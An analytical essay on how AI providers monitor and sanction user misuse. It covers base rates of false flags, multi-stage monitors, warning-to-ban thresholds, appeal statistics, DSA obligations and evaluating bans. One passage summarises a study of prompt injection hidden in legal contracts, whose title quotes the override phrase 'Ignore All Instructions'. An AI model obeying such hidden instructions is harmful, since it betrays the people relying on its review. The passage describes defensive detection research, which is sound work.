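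The main argument for vetted access is that it is often impossible to tell from a request's content whether it is dangerous. Anthropic investigated two researchers who were using Claude to redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. Their work could have produced new painkillers or new poisons, and the classifiers let most of it through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would have blocked much legitimate research. Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users.

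Vetting can greatly reduce the share of misusers among the people with access. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 intends harm, and the checks reject 95% of applicants who intend harm and 10% of honest applicants. About one approved user in 18,000 would then be a misuser. But the checks would also turn away about 100 honest applicants for each misuser they stop. These honest applicants might mostly be people without a well-known employer, such as independent security researchers and scientists at small institutions.

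A rejection rate of 95% is probably optimistic for the most capable misusers, because an identity check can't show what someone intends. One of the users Anthropic banned was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and worked in what the company calls "a credible institutional context". Anthropic does not claim that this researcher meant any harm. Credentials alone would not easily distinguish such a person from others in the same field, so the checks also need to cover the project and the laboratory's safety rules.

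Approved accounts are also more valuable to thieves. Anthropic has seen criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Vetted users therefore still need monitoring, though its main purpose might be to detect when someone else is using their accounts.

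### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, legal trouble and thoughts of suicide. Checking one message for malware reveals little about its author, but several years of messages can reveal a lot, especially if the provider links them to payment details and other accounts. Users who know the provider keeps such a record may avoid asking for help when they need it. Vetted access adds to the privacy risk by attaching a verified name to sensitive research.

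Stored conversations can also end up outside the company. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data, such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but they count requests rather than the people affected. Governments can get old conversations from the company only if it still has them.

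Anthropic forbids its customers from using Claude to score individuals' trustworthiness without their notice or consent. The rule doesn't prohibit content moderation, and a provider could argue that its own account scores count as moderation. But the objection behind the rule still applies, because a person may lose access over a score they have never seen, based on flags they can't challenge. Telling banned users which conversations led to the decision would make appeals fairer, although it would also help some misusers learn what the monitor detects.

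Providers reply that human reviewers see few people's conversations. OpenAI's reviewers examine flagged activity, work in secure systems and have limited access to user information. This protects most users from having a stranger read their chats, but it doesn't answer the objection to keeping the record. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data, because they can't recognise a project spread over weeks if they delete every request immediately.

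Automated analysis can hide individual conversations from staff altogether. A model sorts the conversations into categories, and analysts see only totals for groups large enough that nobody can be identified. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a related approach to study emotional ChatGPT use without researchers having to read the conversations. A provider could similarly calculate what share of its flags falls on the most-flagged 1% of accounts, and whether the same accounts recur six months later, without anyone opening a chat.

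That would be enough to test whether a few users cause most of the harm, but not to act against any of them. Before banning someone, a reviewer normally has to read at least part of what they wrote. A provider could limit the intrusion by storing each account's scores under a code and letting staff see the name and text only when the account passes a set threshold. An independent auditor could check how often staff viewed them.

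A provider could delete the text of conversations after a month and keep only the date, category and severity of each flag. But then a false flag would be almost impossible to correct, since neither the user nor a reviewer could show, for example, that a supposed threat was a line from a novel. The provider could avoid this by keeping the text of flagged conversations longer than the rest, and still delete most of what people write.

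## Choosing thresholds, responses and a mix of monitors

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The monitor would flag 900 harmful accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be harmful.

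The reason is that the base rate, the share of all accounts that are truly harmful, is only one in 10,000 here. If 100,000 of the accounts were sending spam, an equally accurate spam monitor would produce 90,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 90% of its flags would be right.

A second review can remove many of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 810 harmful and 500 harmless accounts remain, so about 62% of the remaining flags are correct. But the provider then misses 190 of the 1,000 harmful accounts instead of 100. At ten minutes per account, one person would also need about a year to review all 10,900 flagged accounts.

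The gain is much smaller if both stages make the same mistakes. Many of the 10,000 harmless accounts probably belong to people such as crime novelists and security researchers, whose conversations look harmful out of context. If the second stage uses a similar model to read the same text, it will often misjudge them again. If it keeps 80% of the false flags instead of 5%, only 9% of the remaining accounts are harmful, hardly better than before. The provider should therefore measure the second stage's error rate on accounts that the first stage flagged, not on random accounts. It can also give the second stage information that the first lacked, such as the account's history.

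*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a two-stage check for instructions hidden in legal contracts to manipulate an AI reviewer. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read every contract, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, checked only those that Haiku flagged. The second stage reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.00% without missing any more attacks, and the combination cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. Replacing the second stage with a rule that ignored flags unless Haiku was 95% confident left a false-alarm rate of 0.53% and caught 84.4% of attacks, compared with 90.0% for the two-stage check.

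The two models evidently made different mistakes, because Haiku alone flagged 80% of a set of harmless control cases and the combination flagged none. But a monitor that flags none of 1,000 harmless documents could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.3%, which would wrongly flag 30,000 of 10 million accounts.

Summary scores can hide a high rate of false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) used simulated company records to test how well language models detect employees who endanger their employer. Two of the models had the same F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, for their final verdicts, but one wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary activity and escalated three people for investigation, while the other wrongly flagged 81.3% and escalated 41.

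### Matching monitors to kinds of harm

No single level of monitoring suits every harm. The next table shows where a provider or employer should probably put most of its effort.

| Kind of harm | Main level of monitoring | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single catastrophic request, such as how to make a nerve agent | Content level, before the user sees the answer | One answer may be enough, and the account may have no earlier flags |
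| Repeated moderate abuse, such as spam or harassment | User level, based on content-level flags | Missing one message does little harm, and repetition helps to distinguish misusers from people with one false flag |
| Slow build-up, such as malware written in small steps | Session level, or user level if the steps are in different sessions | Each step looks innocent, and only the combination shows the purpose |
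| Accidents of heavy users, such as leaks of customer data | Content or session level, for everyone | Heavy users have more accidents even at an average risk per conversation, and a colleague who took over the work would have them too |
| Faults in set-up, such as a test environment connected to the internet | Session level, with incidents grouped by set-up | Anyone who used the same set-up could have the same incident |

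Flags raised at one level are also useful at the others. When a classifier blocks a request for a nerve agent, the flag should still count toward the user-level score, because the person may try again in smaller steps.

Adding monitors increases the number of false flags, though. Suppose a provider has three monitors that make mistakes independently, and each catches 60% of the 1,000 harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the provider acts on every flag, it catches 936 harmful accounts but also acts against about 30,000 harmless ones. If it acts only on accounts that at least two monitors flag, it catches 648 harmful accounts and acts against about 30 harmless ones.

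Real monitors never do this well, because a novelist's murder plot can mislead all three. But the example shows why the rule for combining flags matters as much as the monitors. If a request could lead to catastrophe, a single flag may be enough to withhold the answer, since a mistake deprives the user of only that answer. Before closing an account, the provider can require agreement between monitors that use different evidence.

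### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limited access and termination among the company's possible responses. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and whether the user has broken the rules before, but the page doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be for each response. One reasonable scale would be:

| Response | Effect on the user | Evidence needed |
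|---|---|---|
| Warning | Learns which rule a request seems to break | One plausible flag |
| Friction | Has to wait, confirm or explain before continuing | One plausible flag for an action that is hard to undo, or several weak flags |
| Reduced functions | Loses a tool, or gets more cautious answers on one subject | Repeated flags or one strong flag about that tool or subject |
| Human review | Loses some privacy, because staff read conversations | A realistic chance of a serious violation |
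| Suspension | Loses access for a limited time | A reviewer thinks a serious violation is likely, or the danger is too urgent to wait for a review |
| Ban | Loses access permanently | A confirmed serious violation, or confirmed repeat violations after a warning |

The scale follows from comparing the benefit of acting against a harmful account with the damage of acting against a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the account is harmful is above

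C / (B + C)

where B is the harm that the response prevents if the account is harmful, and C is the harm it does if the account is harmless.

For example, suppose a provider judges that suspending a fraudster prevents 10 units of harm and that wrongly suspending someone does 2 units. It should then suspend accounts that are at least 17% likely to be fraudulent. Making the suspension permanent might prevent another 5 units of harm but do another 20 to an innocent user, so the provider should ban only accounts that are at least 80% likely to be fraudulent. With these values, it should take neither step at the first monitor's 8%, and should suspend but not ban the account at the 62% reached after the second review. The units are moral judgements, and for someone who may be planning a massacre, B would be so large that the provider should suspend the account at a much lower probability.

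Some of OpenAI's newer measures lie in the middle of this scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October 2026, reports that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously if the information could be misused. This is easier to justify on weak evidence than a suspension, because the user keeps access to everything else. Other new limits need no evidence about the user. For instance, ChatGPT will restrict detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking.

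Telling a third party is hard to place on the scale, because the harm of a mistake depends on how that person reacts. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI will notify parents with linked accounts if their child breaks ChatGPT's rules on violence. A parent may be able to help where a ban can't, but a false accusation could cause serious trouble at home, so a human reviewer should normally confirm the violation first.

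The choice of threshold can decide whether a particular account is reported to the police. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's revised criteria would now lead it to report the account that it banned but did not report in June 2025. This is a reason to lower the threshold, but it doesn't show how far, because the letter gives no estimate of how many harmless users the new criteria would also affect.

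### Changing the product or singling out people

Accidents can happen without anyone being at fault, so an employer can often prevent more of them by changing the product than by identifying careless people. Road safety policy moved in this direction in the 1960s, and Haight credits Ralph Nader and William Haddon in particular. Nader argued in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* that car design was an important cause of injuries. Haddon, who later led the federal road safety agency, wanted vehicles that were "safe to have accidents in", and asked why we can ship eggs undamaged but not people.

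For about three decades, the authorities concentrated on changing vehicles and roads, for example with seat belts, air bags and roadside objects that break on impact. Haight, a traffic researcher, calls these efforts "overwhelmingly successful", but this is an overall judgement rather than a measurement of each change. Haight also attributes the fall in injuries partly to an ageing population, increasing urbanisation and changes in driving style.

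Haight compares the seat belt to a lightning rod, which protects a building even though nobody knows where lightning will strike. AI products can have similar protections, which don't require the employer to predict who will make the next mistake. An agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, show the user an email before sending it, and start each task with access only to the folders it needs. A browser can remove customers' names before text reaches a chatbot.

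Product changes can also prevent more incidents than training a few people when most incidents come from people with clean or ordinary records. In the California data, the 3% of drivers with the worst records would have about 8% of the next year's accidents. If a company had 1,000 AI leaks a year and they followed the same pattern, training that stopped every leak by the 3% of employees with the worst records would prevent about 80, while a tool that stopped a quarter of all leaks would prevent 250.

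Product changes can fail too. If an agent asks for permission 100 times for every real mistake, people will learn to click "yes" without reading, so it should ask only before actions that are hard to undo. A restriction also slows everyone down, including people who would never have had an incident, while private training for two employees affects only them. If a few people have far more incidents than colleagues who do the same work with the same settings, helping them directly makes sense.

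Road safety efforts later returned their focus to the driver. By the 1990s, vehicles and roads in rich countries were mostly in good condition, and improving them further had become expensive. The new target was drunk driving. Nobody had found a reliable test for accident-proneness, but police can measure alcohol, and drunkenness is temporary. An AI provider can similarly act on a measurable, temporary condition. For example, it might restrict an agent while the agent has access to a live customer database, without treating the user as permanently risky.

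How an organisation records incidents can also bias this choice. Haight notes that police forms have boxes for the driver and for drunkenness, and that officers typically don't look for causes in the design of the road or vehicle. If a company's incident form has a field for the employee responsible but none for the agent's permissions, every incident will look like a personal failure in its records.

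### Wrongful bans and appeals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Reversals were 10.6% of appeals and 0.37% of bans, but we can't tell from either figure what share of the bans were wrong.

The 10.6% leaves out everyone who never appealed. The 0.37% counts every unchallenged ban as correct, although some innocent users probably switched to a competitor or never learned how to appeal. Both figures also depend on every appeal having been decided correctly.

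Very different error rates could produce the same public numbers. Suppose 0.5% of the bans, or 57,000, were wrong, and 80% of the wrongly banned users appealed. If reviewers recognised 92% of the mistakes, they would reverse about 42,000 bans. Now suppose 2% of the bans, or 228,000, were wrong, but only 20% of those users appealed. Equally good reviewers would again reverse about 42,000 bans.

Comparing periods doesn't show whether mistaken bans became more common. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic listed 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal both then and in the 2026 period, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake in 2026, or it may have become more willing to correct its mistakes, which would be good news.

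The same caution applies to other companies. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of complaints to very large online platforms in the EU, found that the platforms reversed 39.1% of the decisions for which they reported an outcome in the second half of 2025. It calls the reversal rate the closest available thing to a self-graded error rate. But the rate depends heavily on who complains and how generous the reviewers are, so it doesn't show that these platforms are nearly four times as error-prone as Anthropic.

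To estimate what share of its bans are wrong, a provider could have experienced reviewers decide a random sample of them again without knowing the original decisions. It should mix in some accounts that it investigated but did not ban, so the reviewers can't assume that every case ended in a ban. If they found 40 wrongful bans among 2,000 sampled bans, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. For Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 160,000 to 300,000 wrongly banned accounts.

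Sanction counts also need careful definition. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts warnings under suspensions, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. If warnings are common, the suspension total is much higher than the number of people who lost access.

### What EU law requires

The main EU law on these decisions is the Digital Services Act (DSA). The text published by the Council of the European Union requires all the online intermediaries it covers to enforce their rules proportionately and consider users' fundamental rights. Other duties depend on the type of service. Hosting services store information for their users, and online platforms are hosting services that also make that information available to the public.

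Hosting services must give a user clear reasons when they suspend or close an account because of illegal or forbidden content. They have to explain:

- the facts behind the decision
- the law or rule that the user broke
- whether automated tools played a part
- how the user can challenge it

The duty applies only if the company has the user's contact details, and there is an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

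Online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be based on automation alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. Its decision is not binding, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Small companies are mostly exempt from the rules for platforms.

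For repeat offenders, the Act comes close to the graded approach described above. Online platforms must warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and then suspend them for a reasonable period. When deciding whether to suspend someone, platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of the person's posts, their gravity and, if possible, the person's intention. Under these criteria, a heavy user with six violations in 3,000 posts would have a better case against suspension than someone with six in 40.

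It is less clear how much of this applies to AI assistants. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, the first such decision about an AI chatbot. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the classification adds duties from January 2027, including independent audits and access to data for researchers. But the classification is based on ChatGPT's search function, and in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. It is not yet known whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

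The legal scholar Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the Act's three main categories, including hosting. Anthropic considers only some features of its Claude.ai service to be within the Act's scope. A user who loses access over a private conversation may therefore have weaker rights than one who loses a social media account. Outside review may also be harder to get. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, lists six social media services whose decisions it reviews, and no AI assistants.

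OpenAI does offer appeals by email, but its public policy promises only that it "may" tell users the reasons for a decision.

The Act also requires companies to report complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of their automated tools. It sensibly lists the error rate separately from reversals, since one can't replace the other.

### Checking that a policy works

Because of regression to the mean, a provider that suspends its most-flagged accounts will usually see fewer flags from them afterwards, even if the suspensions changed nobody's behaviour. To measure the suspensions' effect, the provider has to compare these accounts with similar ones that it treated differently.

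Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, made such a comparison on Facebook without running an experiment. A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, and above a higher one deleted them and warned the user. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what users do next probably comes from the different treatment.

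The threshold didn't decide every case, because Facebook could also delete a comment after a user report, for instance. The researchers therefore divided the difference in later violations by the difference in how often deletion happened:

effect = (V₁ − V₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

Here V is the average number of later violations, D is the share of comments that Facebook deleted, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean just above and just below the threshold. If authors whose comments were just above the threshold averaged 0.20 later violations and those just below it averaged 0.26, and Facebook deleted 80% of the comments just above and 20% of those just below, a deletion would lead to 0.1 fewer later violations (−0.06 / 0.6 = −0.1).

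The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American users in the summer of 2022. Among users without a recent violation, deleting a comment led to about 0.12 fewer violations per user over the next seven days, roughly half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Users whose comments were deleted also commented less at first. That effect faded, but the reduction in violations lasted at least four weeks.

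Deletion seemed to work on repeat offenders too. Facebook also suspended them for a day, and the researchers excluded that day from the follow-up period. Over four weeks, they had 0.28 fewer violations, compared with 0.19 fewer for first-time offenders, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect was larger for repeat offenders. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later violations in either group.

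These results apply only near the thresholds that Facebook used. A user whose comment scored far above the deletion threshold might ignore the warning. Facebook usually hid comments that scored just below that threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. People who post angry comments may also respond to a warning more readily than people who commit fraud for a living.

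An AI provider could use the same method with its account scores. If it restricts accounts with 50 points or more, it could compare those that reached 50 to 52 points with those that stopped at 48 to just under 50. This works only if users can't deliberately stay just below the threshold and the provider keeps monitoring both groups equally.

For mild responses, a randomized experiment gives a clearer answer. Suppose a provider selects 10,000 accounts with many flags and warns a random half of them. Each half had 10,000 flags in the month before the warnings. In the month after, the warned half has 4,000 and the other half has 5,000. A before-and-after comparison of the warned accounts would show a 60% drop, but flags fell by 50% without warnings, so the warnings reduced flags by only 20%, from 5,000 to 4,000. Random assignment is harder to defend for serious misuse, because the provider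 would knowingly leave some dangerous accounts alone. It could compare two restrictions instead.

When judging whether bans work, the provider also has to count displacement, the misuse that continues under another account or on another service. A banned account can't commit further violations, so looking only at that account makes every ban seem successful. After the Tumbler Ridge attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary acknowledges that this happened despite a system meant to detect people who return after a ban.

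Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts that, judging by a comparison group, would otherwise have committed 3,000 violations in the next three months. It finds 900 violations on new accounts that it links to the same people, so the bans seem to have prevented 2,100. But if the provider recognises only half of the violations by people who return, those people committed 1,800 and the bans prevented only 1,200. Even that estimate doesn't subtract violations by people who moved to a competitor.

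Social media researchers can sometimes follow people from one service to another. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset on the effects of moderation, includes several cases in which Reddit banned a community and many of its members rebuilt it on Voat, a similar site. Many kept their usernames, so researchers can compare their behaviour before and after the move. For one community, r/greatawakening, the dataset covers what members did elsewhere on Reddit after the ban and what those who moved did on Voat.

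This approach misses everyone who chose a new name, as AI misusers who want to avoid detection have good reason to do. A provider can partly check for unrecognised returns by using random samples to estimate total misuse before and after a wave of bans, then comparing the change with the change in a type of misuse that the bans did not target. If total misuse barely changes after the provider bans thousands of accounts, most of the banned users may have returned under new names.
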